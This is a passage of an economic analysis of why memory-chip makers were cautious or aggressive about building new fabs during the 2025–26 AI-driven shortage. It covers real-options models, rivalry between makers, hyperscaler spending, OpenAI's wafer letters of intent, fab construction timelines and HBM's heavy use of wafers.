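In the example, the company must decide immediately, but usually it can wait. A company that could build a factory but hasn't is like the holder of a stock option, who may buy a share at a fixed price but doesn't have to. Economists call the company's opportunity to build a real option. Building the factory uses up the option, and the company can't get its money back if a glut follows, because few buyers want a memory fab then.

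Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains the idea with an imaginary factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. Widgets sell for $100 now. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

If the company builds now, its expected income is worth $1,100 today, so it makes $300. If it waits a year, it builds only if the price has risen. The factory would then be worth $1,650, for a profit of $850. Half of $850, discounted by a year's interest, is $386. Waiting is therefore worth $86 more, even though building now is profitable and the company gives up its first widget by waiting.

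Being able to wait changes the decision a lot, even for a company that doesn't dislike risk. If the company had to build now or never, it should build unless the probability of a price fall was above 80%. Since it can wait, it should build now only if that probability is below 12%.

In Pindyck's more general model, which comes from McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, the factory's value changes at random all the time. A company facing a cost of I should wait until the value reaches

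V* = I × β ÷ (β − 1)

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

Here r is the interest rate, σ measures how much the factory's value varies from year to year, and δ is the yearly cost of waiting as a share of that value. With r and δ at 4% and σ at 20%, β is 2, so the company should wait until the factory is worth twice its cost. If σ rises to 30%, it should wait until the factory is worth almost 2.8 times its cost. *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm* (1986), an earlier paper by Pindyck, concludes that a company should also build much less capacity when demand is uncertain and it can't reverse the investment.

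In the memory example, suppose the company could wait a year to learn whether a slump was coming, but would lose one year's income from the fab by doing so. It would then build only if demand was strong, and would make $8 billion instead of $15 billion. Waiting is better than building immediately if the probability of a slump is above 41%. When the company had to decide immediately, the probability had to be above 60% for not building to be the better choice.

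This probably overstates the benefit for a real memory maker. Waiting until January 2027 would not have revealed what AI companies would buy in 2029. High memory prices are also temporary, unlike the widget price, so a company that waits can miss most of the profit. McDonald and Siegel's model can represent the arrival of competitors as a steady fall in a project's value. In their example, a project would only break even if the company built it today. If the project's value has no tendency to rise or fall, the right to build it later is worth 25 cents per dollar of cost, and the company should build once the project is worth twice its cost. If the value tends to fall by 5% a year, that right is worth only 6.3 cents, and the company should build once the project is worth about 1.2 times its cost.

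Long construction times weaken the argument further. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, found that if construction takes long enough, a moderate amount of uncertainty can increase investment. A company that waits for good news before building must then wait years for the new factory's output. By starting early, it keeps the option to stop partway if the news is bad. Samsung did roughly this with the memory factory whose construction it slowed when demand was weak and sped up again in late 2025.

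### The effect on existing sales

So far the company has treated the price of memory as something it can't influence. This is reasonable for a small producer, but a large one has to consider how its new output will affect the price of everything else it sells.

Suppose the company in the example makes a fifth of the world's memory. The new fab raises its output by a quarter and therefore world supply by 5%. If each extra 1% of supply lowers the price by 1%, the company gets 5% less for its existing output, which costs it $2 billion a year when demand is strong and $1 billion a year in a slump. Over five years, this reduces the fab's gain from $15 billion to $5 billion and increases its loss from $10 billion to $15 billion. Not building is now the better choice if the probability of a slump is above 25%.

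The general rule is that one more unit of output adds

P × (1 − s ÷ e)

to a company's revenue, where P is the price, s is the company's share of the market and e is the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases when the price falls by 1%. In the example s is 0.2 and e is 1, so each extra chip adds only 80% of its price.

At the end of 2025, a shortage of about 10% raised prices by half, which implies that e was about 0.2. At that level, a company with a fifth of the market gains no revenue from selling more, and a larger company loses revenue. Samsung and SK Hynix together had about 70% of the DRAM market. But a fab takes years to open, and e would be higher by then because buyers would have had time to redesign their products. The 0.2 figure is more relevant to output that a company could add within months, for example by running idle machines.

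A new company has no existing sales to protect, so its break-even probability for the same fab is still 60%. It would build in many situations where an established company would not.

### What shareholders wanted

Investors pay a lower multiple of expected earnings for a company whose profits are unpredictable. A company that reliably earns $3 billion a year is worth $60 billion at 20 times earnings. One that averages $4 billion a year but with wild swings is worth only $40 billion at 10 times earnings. Managers who give up some profit to avoid slumps could therefore make their shareholders richer.

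Sandisk's chief executive, David Goeckeler, said in January 2026 that the company wanted to keep investing but "not go through these huge episodic periods of losing money", quoted in The Daily Upside's *Memory Shortage Boosts Sandisk — and May Kill Personal Computers* (2026). Sandisk's shares had returned 559% in 2025. By 22 January they had more than doubled again, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026). The four companies in Gallagher's column had been the best performers in the S&P 500 since the end of 2024.

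Investors were debating whether memory was still cyclical. Joe Tigay, a portfolio manager at Equity Armor Investments, said that "the playbook needs to be torn up". BNP Paribas's Karl Ackerman thought that Seagate and Western Digital deserved more than 20 times earnings. Mark Bronzo of Rye Strategic Partners agreed that memory shares deserved higher multiples, but thought it could be dangerous that almost everyone now wanted to own them. Francisco Jeronimo of IDC called the boom "a profound, long-term change that may last for two or three years". Even if he was right, two or three years was hardly enough time to open a new fab, let alone earn back its cost.

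The share-price gains in 2025 are poor evidence that investors were rewarding restraint, because soaring memory prices would have lifted the shares of almost any supplier. Price-to-earnings multiples are slightly better evidence. Seagate, which was refusing to make more drives, traded at around 24 times expected earnings, while Micron, which was building fabs, traded at less than 11. But a low multiple during a boom can mean that investors expect profits to fall.

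Better evidence comes from March 2026, when Micron raised its planned capital spending for the fiscal year to more than $25 billion. Analysts had expected $22.4 billion, and Bloomberg reported that the spending overshadowed a generally upbeat forecast.

Restraint had not convinced investors that the cycle was over, either. Axios reported that Micron's shares fell 15.5% and Sandisk's fell 23.3% in the first two days of July, although Sandisk's were still up about 3,700% over 12 months. Micron's valuation multiple dropped from 11 to 7 in the weeks after it announced excellent results and described its new long-term contracts. In *Burry's take on memory chipmakers is spot on* (The Star, 2026), Bloomberg columnist Shuli Ren attributes the fall in memory shares to worries about demand from Meta and Apple. The investor Michael Burry, who was betting against Micron, saw the large expansion planned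 in South Korea as "the beginning of the end".

### The costs of holding back

Chey Tae-won, chairman of the group that controls SK Hynix, made one of the clearest arguments against restraint. In July 2026 he called memory prices "abnormally high" and said they had to come down for the chip makers' own sake, according to Morales (2026), in *Memory chip boss admits RAM prices are 'abnormally high'*. Webull's *SK Hynix Says AI Memory Prices Are Too High* reports his warning that a long shortage would attract new producers. They might be Chinese companies, government-backed projects or large technology companies that wanted more control over their supply.

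Chey may have had political reasons for saying this. TechNews' *有人施壓？SK 崔泰源：記憶體太貴、考慮赴美設廠* (2026) reports that trade pressure was one reason the group was considering a fab in the United States. Still, SK Hynix was profiting heavily from high prices, so its chairman had little obvious reason to exaggerate the harm they could do.

Customers can respond in ways that outlast the shortage. If memory stays expensive, makers of phones, computers and game consoles may build fewer devices or delay upgrades. A company that redesigns a product to use less memory may keep the new design after prices fall. Other customers look for new suppliers. Apple was lobbying the US government to limit the political fallout if it bought memory from China's ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which the Pentagon has blacklisted.

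Elon Musk went further, criticizing Samsung and SK Hynix over their prices and pursuing in-house chip manufacturing through a project called Terafab. Lee reports that Handy defended the two companies, arguing that if one supplier charged less than its competitors, the first buyers would take its entire supply and leave nothing for its other customers. This is a good defence of charging the market price for existing chips, but it doesn't establish how many factories a company should build.

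High prices also help rivals pay for their own factories. CXMT made a profit of more than 20 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 and planned to raise at least 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.3 billion) by selling shares. Nam (2026) reported in *Is CXMT real threat to memory dominance of Samsung, SK hynix?* that the shares rose 470% on their first day of trading in Shanghai in July. A company that holds back during a shortage loses some sales for a few years, but a competitor that grows during that time may last for decades.

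Suppose, in the worked example, that a newcomer will build a fab of the same size if and only if the established company doesn't. World supply is then the same either way, so the established company can't protect its existing sales by holding back, and the break-even probability rises from 25% back to 60%.

Adding capacity to deter a newcomer works only if it would keep the newcomer out. It might discourage a technology company thinking about making its own memory. It is less likely to discourage CXMT, since China's government treats memory chips as a strategic asset as well as a source of profit.

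### Why restraint is unstable

An established rival can also change the calculation. Suppose two companies, both the size of the one in the example, are each deciding whether to build a fab. Each new fab lowers the price by 5% for everyone. The table shows one company's result over five years if demand stays strong, excluding its profit from the conversion.

| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
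|---|---|---|
| Company does not build | $0 | −$10 billion |
| Company builds | +$5 billion | −$7.5 billion |

The company does better by building, whatever its rival does, and the same is true for the rival. So both build, and each ends up $7.5 billion worse off than if neither had. Economists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint would be good for both companies, but each has a reason to abandon it. (Whether the real makers tried to solve this problem by coordinating is a separate question.)

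The risk of a slump changes the result. A company gains from building alone if the probability of a slump is below 25%, but it gains from building alongside its rival only if the probability is below about 13%. Between those figures, one new fab is profitable on average, but two are not. If the probability is 20%, for instance, a company that builds alone makes $1 billion on average, while its rival loses $9 billion. Each company therefore wants to commit before the other does.

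This race weakens the argument for waiting. Pindyck notes that a company may have to invest quickly to pre-empt its competitors. Grenadier (2002) modelled several companies that each choose how much to invest based on the others' plans, and found that competition "drastically erodes" the value of waiting. *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a survey of such models, concludes that the threat of new competitors favours earlier investment, whether their arrival is foreseeable or random.

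Restraint can still last for a while because the same few companies compete year after year, and each may hold back for fear of provoking its rivals to expand too. But retaliation is slow. Rivals may not notice a new fab until it is well under way, and their own fabs would take years to build. By then the first company has spent its money and will keep its fab running even at low prices.

Patel and Ahmad (2022) wrote in *Samsung Backstabs The DRAM Cartel* that the three big DRAM makers had raised and cut their capital expenditure together for about seven years, with little change in market share. When demand collapsed in 2022, Micron and SK Hynix cut back sharply, but Samsung kept spending. Patel and Ahmad thought Samsung wanted to take market share from its rivals and perhaps permanently reduce their number, and they predicted "pure carnage".

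They were right about the losses, but Samsung also suffered badly and eventually had to cut production, and both its DRAM rivals survived. Even so, people at Micron and SK Hynix had good reason to wonder how long Samsung would keep its November 2025 promise to avoid oversupply.

By mid-2026 Samsung and SK Hynix were expanding aggressively. Taiwan's much smaller memory makers, including Nanya and Winbond, also raised capital spending, but TrendForce reported that they were putting the money into newer processes and niche products instead of trying to match the Korean companies' scale.

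## What would happen to new factories if AI spending slowed?

The companies racing to add capacity in 2026 all relied on much the same customers. Whether a fab that opens in 2028 makes money will depend largely on how many servers a handful of cloud companies are installing then.

### How few buyers the industry depends on

Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) put data centres' share of 2026 bit demand above 50% for both DRAM and NAND for the first time. Sandisk's David Goeckeler gave the same share for NAND late in the year and expected it to reach 60% in 2027, according to 199IT's *闪迪CEO：数据中心占NAND总需求50%，2027年预计达60%* (2026). Hard-drive makers depend on data centres even more. In the quarter to September 2025, Western Digital got nearly 90% of its revenue from cloud customers, and Seagate got about 80% from data centres.

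AI accounts for only part of this demand. TrendForce cited an estimate by Taiwan's Commercial Times that AI would use the equivalent of nearly 20% of DRAM capacity in 2026, counting each gigabyte of HBM as four gigabytes of standard DRAM. The rest of the data-centre share goes into ordinary servers, but Micron attributed part of that demand to AI agents, which start jobs on ordinary servers as they work. A slowdown in AI would therefore affect more than the 20%, though probably less than all the DRAM that data centres buy.

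A few companies make most of the purchases. TrendForce tracks the capital spending of nine cloud companies, and Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle account for nearly 90% of the total, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that the first four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They planned to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, up from about $640 billion in January. In May, TrendForce expected spending by all nine to grow 79% in 2026. By October, it expected 106% growth, to $957 billion, and then more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

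Much of the increase in spending reflects higher prices. In August, TrendForce expected the nine companies' spending to rise about 90% in 2026 but shipments of AI servers to rise only 31%. Later that month, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and NAND would make up 47% of cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when total spending would rise another 50%.

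By those figures, for every $100 the companies spend in 2026, $47 goes on memory and $53 on everything else. In 2027 they would spend $150, $102 of it on memory and $48 on everything else. Memory would account for all of the growth, and spending on processors, buildings and power equipment would fall by 9%. That is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's expectation that server shipments will keep growing, so the 68% estimate for memory's share may be too high. But if it is even roughly right, customers' budgets are growing partly because memory makers are raising prices, so a memory maker can't treat those growing budgets as proof of growing demand.

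### How slower growth becomes a surplus

AI spending doesn't have to fall for a glut to form. Demand only has to grow more slowly than supply.

Suppose that the market starts in balance, with makers supplying 100 units of memory a year. Data centres buy 50 and everyone else buys the other 50. Supply then grows by 20%, which is about what Micron expected for NAND in 2026 and slightly less than it expected for DRAM. Demand outside data centres grows by 5%. If s is the data-centre share, d the growth in data-centre demand and o the growth in other demand, then total demand grows by

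s × d + (1 − s) × o

Data-centre demand has to grow by 35% just to use up the new supply. The table shows what happens if it grows more slowly.

| Growth in data-centre demand | Growth in total demand | Surplus, as a share of demand |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 20% | None |
| 25% | 15% | 4% |
| 15% | 10% | 9% |
| 0% | 2.5% | 17% |
| −10% | −2.5% | 23% |

At the end of 2025, a shortage of about 10% raised memory prices by half. If prices respond as strongly to a surplus, a slowdown in data-centre demand growth to 15% would be enough to halve them. If data centres account for 60% of total demand, Goeckeler's figure for 2027, each ten-point drop in their growth would take six points off total growth, rather than the five it would take at a 50% share.

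The real market started with unmet demand, which gives the makers some protection. If customers initially want 10% more than the makers can supply, and data-centre growth drops to 15% while supply keeps growing at 20%, the shortage disappears in the first year and a surplus of about 8% appears only in the second. The backlog therefore delays a surplus by roughly a year, provided that it consists of real demand.

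Memory sales are also more volatile than the use of AI, because cloud companies buy memory mainly when they install servers. Suppose a company has 120 servers and replaces a sixth of them each year, in line with the six-year useful life Google gives its servers. If its customers' use of AI is growing by 50% a year, it buys 60 servers to expand and 20 as replacements, or 80 in all. The next year it has 180 servers, but growth in use slows to 25%. It now buys 45 to expand and 30 as replacements, or 75 in all, which is 6% fewer than the year before even though AI use is still growing.

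If every data-centre customer did the same, the surplus in the example would be about 21%. New servers usually contain more memory than old ones, which would reduce the surplus. If each new server had 25% more memory, data-centre demand would still rise by 17% and the surplus would be about 8%.

### Empty buildings or full fabs

High profits would cushion the first price falls. 鲍's *美光电话会* reports that Micron had a gross margin of 87% in the quarter to early September 2026, which means that memory it sold for $100 cost about $13 to make. If prices halved and costs stayed the same, that memory would sell for $50 and still bring in a gross profit of about $37. In the year before the 2022–23 slump, memory that Micron sold for $100 had cost about $55 to make, so the same fall in price would have wiped out its gross profit.

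A new fab has less protection from a slowdown because it earns nothing toward its cost until it opens. The effect depends on when the slowdown comes. Micron told investors in March that its construction spending would grow faster than its equipment spending in both fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2027, because it needed cleanrooms first. It also said it would keep adjusting its supply plans to the market. If orders weakened in 2027, it could finish a building and put off buying many of the machines, which usually cost more than the building.

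By 2029, memory makers would largely have lost the option of leaving new cleanrooms empty. Micron, for example, expects the first wafers from its new NAND fab in Singapore in the second half of 2028, and its first Idaho fab should have been running for more than a year by then. Once machines are installed, the owner has good reason to keep running them even at a loss. If AI spending slowed in 2027, some cleanrooms would stay empty, but by 2029 the fabs would be full and their output would add to the glut.

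### Did customers order more than they needed?

How long the backlog would last depends partly on duplicate orders. Suppose a computer maker needs 90 chips, fears that no supplier will deliver in full, and orders 60 from each of three suppliers, for a total of twice what it needs. When chips become easier to get, it cancels half, and each supplier loses orders that had looked normal on its own books.

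Several events in the winter of 2025–26 fit this pattern but don't prove it. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta reportedly told suppliers that they would take as much memory as they could get, whatever the price. Orders like these can't be used to measure need because they specify no quantity. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) described "aggressive additional orders" from cloud companies that were adding ordinary servers as well as AI servers. Those companies had a reason to want more memory, so the extra orders may have been entirely genuine.

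Inventories are more informative than orders, but they also gave mixed signs. Lenovo said late in 2025 that its memory inventories were about 50% above normal, but *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026) reports that total DRAM inventories fell from 9.5 weeks of supply in July to three weeks in early December. Some customers were clearly stockpiling, but there wasn't enough spare memory for everyone to do so.

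By the autumn of 2026, duplicates probably made up a smaller share of orders. Customers had committed to take more than 75% of Micron's 2027 output, and many had paid deposits under multi-year contracts. Deposits discourage buyers from ordering the same chips twice, because they must put down money each time.

### OpenAI's 900,000 wafers

The most famous deal of the shortage consisted of letters of intent rather than firm orders. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, signed them with Samsung and SK Hynix in October 2025. They covered up to 900,000 wafers of memory a month for Stargate, its programme of giant data centres. News reports described that amount as about 40% of the world's DRAM output.

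A letter of intent normally records what the parties hope to agree on later, and it doesn't usually oblige the customer to buy anything or the supplier to reserve capacity. OpenAI also wanted the wafers much later than many reports implied. Kim Yong-beom, a South Korean presidential adviser, said that OpenAI was seeking the 900,000 wafers in 2029, and he gave no volumes for earlier years. Burch estimates that in February 2026 Samsung could process about 680,000 wafers a month and SK Hynix about 620,000. OpenAI's full amount would have taken 69% of their combined capacity, and the 40% figure makes sense only as a share of a much larger future industry.

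Burch also argues that OpenAI was seeking far more memory than it needed. A full ten-gigawatt Stargate would contain about 3 million of Nvidia's GB200 boards, each using about half a wafer of memory. Burch calculates that this would take about 3 million wafers, or less than 30% of the 10.8 million that OpenAI would receive in a year. But 3 million boards at half a wafer each should take only about 1.5 million wafers, or 14%.

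Even the corrected figure doesn't show that OpenAI was hoarding. It compares a year of purchases at the maximum rate in 2029 with the needs of one project using 2025 hardware. OpenAI might build more data centres by then, and later processors will probably need more memory. Burch also suggests that OpenAI may have wanted to corner the supply so that people couldn't run AI models on their own devices. This is speculation, and a letter of intent would be a poor way to corner the supply because it takes no chips off the market.

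The announcement could still have made the shortage worse. Burch says it pushed up prices for all kinds of memory. A computer maker that believed OpenAI was about to take 40% of the world's DRAM had good reason to stock up immediately. It is unclear how much of the 900,000 has since become firm orders. A memory maker planning a fab could keep one customer's unconfirmed figure for 2029 in mind, but that figure didn't justify spending $20 billion.

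### TurboQuant and the effect of greater efficiency

Better software could also reduce customers' need for memory. On 24 March 2026 Google highlighted TurboQuant, its researchers' method for compressing the data that a language model keeps in memory while it works. Much of this data is the key-value cache, a record of the conversation so far that saves the model from reprocessing it for each new word. TurboQuant randomly rotates the data to spread the information evenly, then stores each number with far fewer bits. In tests, it cut the memory required to about a sixth and ran up to eight times faster on Nvidia's H100 processor.

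Shares in Micron, Sandisk, Western Digital and Seagate all fell, a reaction that was hard to justify. TurboQuant compresses the cache but not the model. If the cache takes up 40% of an AI server's memory, shrinking it to a sixth of its size reduces the total memory needed by a third. Hard drives don't hold the working cache, so the fall in Western Digital's and Seagate's shares probably reflected investors' nervousness more than the method itself.

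Optimists replied that cheaper AI would lead people to use more of it. The economist William Stanley Jevons made a similar argument in 1865, when he noted that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. Whether the same happens with memory depends on how strongly customers respond to lower costs.

If a new method halves the memory needed for each AI task, total memory use rises only if the number of tasks more than doubles. If memory makes up half the cost of a task, the method cuts the cost of the task by a quarter. For a 25% price cut to double the number of tasks, demand has to be very responsive, with an elasticity of about 2.4 (ln 2 ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.75)). If memory makes up 68% of the cost, the required elasticity is about 1.7. Jevons's effect is therefore possible, but it requires a much stronger response than people who invoke it usually assume.

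During a shortage, when a lack of memory limits how many tasks a cloud company can run, the company can immediately use any memory it saves to serve waiting customers. It can also let its models handle longer documents and conversations. In January, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a slide reading "Context is the new bottleneck", a reference to the amount of text a model can consider at once.

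In the months after TurboQuant appeared, memory sales and cloud spending both kept growing. Micron's revenue rose 31% in the quarter to early September, and the four large cloud companies planned to spend at least $80 billion more in 2026 than they had planned in January. Meta expects to make its Muse AI more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, yet in October it raised the lower end of its 2026 spending range. This is good evidence against the fear that one compression method would end the boom. It doesn't settle whether efficiency savings reduce demand, because demand might have grown even faster without them.

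### Was the spending likely to last?

By late 2026 there was little sign of the slowdown that memory makers had feared in January. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expected a significant increase. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity. Fitzgerald thought the four companies would probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

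They and their customers had also committed to very large future purchases. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion of purchase commitments. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had disclosed about $895 billion of its own, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The two figures shouldn't be added together, because Anthropic rents computing from Google, and some of what Google has agreed to buy may be for Anthropic's use. Meeting these commitments also depends on the companies' ability to pay, and Anthropic's $895 billion is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

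That revenue was growing very fast, but more slowly than before. According to Fortune, Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up 47% from the second, after growing 144% the quarter before. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, had been roughly unchanged at about $50 billion for two months, Fortune reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, although the company said it was "rapidly growing".

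The Next Web put OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion. Together, the two companies took in about $27 billion in a quarter when the four cloud companies spent $210 billion on equipment and buildings. The comparison is crude, because the cloud companies also sell AI services to many other customers and use AI in their own products, and their buildings will last for decades. Still, the spending depends on revenue that mostly doesn't exist yet. As in the example of the 120 servers, slower growth in that revenue could reduce memory purchases long before the revenue itself fell.

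The cloud companies were also running out of spare cash. Fitzgerald calculates that the four had $62 billion left after capital spending in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they brought in during the third quarter. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free cash flow across the six largest hyperscalers in both 2026 and 2027, and expects debt and leases to cover more of the cost.

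In late November the Bank of England warned that this borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and that the Bank considered AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Memory makers could therefore face a sudden slowdown. A cloud company that pays for its data centres from its own profits can keep building through a period of doubt if its managers want to, but one that borrows also needs lenders to stay confident.

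Forecasts for memory diverged. Micron told investors on 30 September that supply would be much tighter in its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years than in 2026, and that it couldn't see when the market would return to balance. Chiang (2026), in *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall*, reported that Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy, expected the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027, followed by a possible downturn in 2029 as AI applications changed what customers needed. Micron knows its order book better than a consultancy does, but it also benefits when customers believe memory will stay scarce.

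Spot prices for consumer NAND, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, were already falling by December. Goeckeler told investors to ignore them because large customers buy under multi-year agreements. He was right that the spot market had become a poor guide to what data centres were paying. But half of NAND demand still came from outside data centres, much of it from consumer devices. The more that demand weakens, the faster data-centre demand has to grow to fill the new fabs.

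## Could the makers have built faster if they had wanted to?

Even a maker with no fear of a slump would have needed years to open a fab. Christopher Moore, a marketing vice president at Micron, told the website Wccftech that the shortage was unlikely to ease before 2028, because fabs are complicated to build and customers have to approve the chips the fabs produce. TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly Sees Memory Crunch Through 2028* (2026) reported his comments on 12 January.

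Moore was describing makers that could not build faster, while Gallagher had described makers that did not want to. A maker with angry customers has a reason to prefer Moore's explanation. One way to check it is to ask whether more money would have produced more memory in time. If so, the maker chose to forgo the extra output, and if not, its fear of a glut made no difference to how much it produced.

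### How long each stage takes

A new fab first needs a site and permits. Micron announced its New York project in 2022 but broke ground only in January 2026, after a long environmental review. A company that already owns land beside a working fab can skip much of this. Micron was still designing its second Idaho fab in September 2025 and had begun preparing the ground by March 2026.

The building comes next, including the cleanroom and the systems that supply it with filtered air, very pure water, gases and power. Micron was preparing the ground for an expansion in Hiroshima in March 2026. It plans to move equipment into its new factory there in the second half of 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026).

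Technicians then install the machines and adjust them until most of the chips on each wafer work. Micron's purchase of a fab in Tongluo, Taiwan, suggests how long this takes when the building already exists. Micron completed the purchase from the chip maker Powerchip in March 2026. Three months later, according to the *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Earnings Call*, it expected the first meaningful shipments in the middle of 2027.

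Large customers also test and approve the chips before they buy in volume. Moore expected this process to delay substantial output from the first Idaho fab until 2028, although its first wafers were due in 2027.

| Stage | Micron's example | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | New York, from announcement to groundbreaking | More than 3 years |
| Building and cleanroom | Hiroshima, from ground preparation to first machines | 2½ years |
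| Machines and first sales | Tongluo, from purchase to meaningful shipments | 15 months |
| Ramp and customer approval | First Idaho fab, from first wafers to substantial output | At least 6 months |

The stages overlap, so adding up their times would exaggerate the total. Micron expects its second Idaho fab to produce its first wafers in late 2028, less than three years after groundwork began. The New York fab will take about four years from groundbreaking. The first Idaho fab will have taken nearly five years from groundbreaking in September 2022 to its first wafers, but it is a poor guide to the minimum because Micron cut its investment soon after breaking ground, and some of that time was the company's choice.

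### What Micron gained by hurrying

By early 2026 Micron had a reason to build faster and the money to do it. In the two quarters to February, it had $10.8 billion left after capital spending. It used $4.3 billion to repay debt and $650 million to buy back shares.

Hurrying gained Micron a few months at most. In December 2025 it moved the first Idaho wafers up to mid-2027, no more than six months earlier than planned. By June 2026 it had raised its planned capital spending by at least another $5 billion, but the Idaho date had not changed. It brought the first meaningful shipments from Tongluo forward by about three months.

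Micron's New York project followed much the same pattern. The company poured the first concrete in July, more than a quarter ahead of schedule (Obando, 2026, *Micron pours first concrete at $100B New York chip fab*). A Korean news report on the ceremony gave 2029 as the start of DRAM production (박, 2026, *4년 기다린 마이크론 뉴욕 메가팹…2029년부터 D램 생산*). But in December, *Albany just ran its first wafers on a new chipmaking tool* (2026) still gave Micron's date for the first wafers as 2030.

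Micron's managers blamed long construction times, permits, a shortage of skilled tradespeople and the need for more electricity infrastructure. Spending more helps with some of these, but slowly. Other chip makers and data-centre builders want the same electricians and pipefitters, and higher wages draw workers from other sites long before they increase the number of trained workers. The staff who will run the fabs need training too. In December 2026, ten people in Albany were training for the kind of technician jobs the New York fab will offer.

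The supply of blank wafers was a different sort of limit, one that money could fix, because it came partly from a supplier's capital discipline. GlobalWafers, a Taiwanese company, has the only American plant that makes 300-millimetre wafers, the size that modern memory fabs use. Its chief executive had publicly set conditions for expanding the plant, in Sherman, Texas. *Micron lifts U.S. spending to $250 billion* (James, 2026) reports that Micron met them in July 2026 with $500 million of financing and a ten-year supply deal. GlobalWafers had apparently been waiting for a customer's commitment, as the memory makers were.

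### Quicker ways to make more memory

Makers could increase output in several ways without waiting for a new building. The simplest was to add machines to their existing cleanrooms, as Samsung and Micron were doing, but TrendForce's Avril Wu had expected the floor space to run out by the end of 2026. Micron was also upgrading older machines.

Converting lines to a denser process needs less new space. Micron expected 1-gamma, its newest DRAM process, to account for most of its DRAM bits by mid-2026. But each new process increases the number of bits on a wafer by less than the one before, so makers need more wafers, and therefore more cleanroom space, to keep output growing at the same rate. The newest processes also rely more on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them. Micron signed a multiyear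 supply agreement with ASML, mainly for later processes.

Restarting idle lines would have been faster still, since the machines are already in place and a wafer takes only a few months to process. Makers had that option in 2024, after the large production cuts of the slump. But by December 2025 Micron was telling investors that it was getting as much output as it could from its existing fabs. Makers can also move unused machines to newer lines or strip them for parts, so idle lines don't stay available indefinitely. Micron's statements in 2026 give no sign that any large maker kept DRAM lines idle to support prices, though one could have done so.

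The answer is less clear for NAND flash. In September 2025 Micron was still expanding production on its newest NAND process in line with market demand, so it could have increased output faster and chose not to. Within months it had far more NAND orders than it could fill.

Some companies were also using NAND cleanrooms for DRAM. DRAM needs a different mix of machines, so the change takes time and money, but it avoids the wait for a new building. Across the industry, it meant more DRAM but less NAND, when both were scarce. Micron's managers listed it among the constraints on NAND supply.

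Samsung and SK Hynix also face a legal limit outside their control. Both have large factories in China, where US export rules make it harder to bring in advanced equipment. *Why the Memory Crunch Is Almost Impossible to Solve* (Ramkumar, Winkler and Huang, 2026) reports that some large consumer-technology companies asked American officials to make it easier for the two to increase production there.

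Micron's successive forecasts suggest how much all these methods could add. Between December 2025 and June 2026, it raised its forecast for 2026 growth in the industry's DRAM shipments from about 20% to the low to mid 20s. If that means 23%, the makers would ship about 2.5% more DRAM than Micron had first expected (1.23 ÷ 1.20). Micron didn't change its forecast for NAND. Meanwhile, its average DRAM price roughly doubled in the two quarters to February and then kept rising.

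The December forecast already assumed that makers were trying to increase output, so the revision reflects only part of their response to high prices. Even so, caution alone can't easily explain such a small increase. Micron had a gross margin of 75% in the quarter to February, and adding output in an existing building was much less risky than building a new fab.

### Why HBM takes so many wafers

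Makers could also change what they made on their DRAM wafers. One bit of HBM uses as much wafer capacity as three bits of DDR5, so each wafer moved to HBM reduces the maker's total bit output.

HBM takes up the extra area for several reasons. The chips in an HBM stack exchange data through thousands of vertical connections that pass through the silicon, and these take up space that could have held memory cells. HBM also moves far more data at once than ordinary DRAM, so it needs more circuitry around the cells. HBM4, which entered volume production in 2026, has 2,048 data lines per stack, twice as many as its predecessor. Each stack also has a logic chip beneath the memory chips that stores no data for the customer, and Micron makes that chip itself for HBM4. Micron was also still making HBM4 on the process before 1-gamma, so it fit fewer bits on each wafer.

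Stacking also wastes some good chips. If each chip had a 99% chance of being added successfully and one failure ruined the whole stack, 89% of 12-chip stacks would work (0.99¹²), but only 85% of 16-chip stacks. Every failed stack contains mostly good chips that a maker could have sold separately.

These problems get worse as HBM becomes faster and taller. According to TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026), Micron's Sumit Sadana confirmed the 3-to-1 ratio for HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, in August 2026. He expected the ratio to approach 4 to 1 with HBM4E, the generation after HBM4.

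Suppose that a maker's wafers would yield 100 units of memory if they all went into ordinary DRAM. If it uses a share h of them for HBM, and each bit of HBM takes the place of r ordinary bits, its total output is

100 × (1 − h + h ÷ r)

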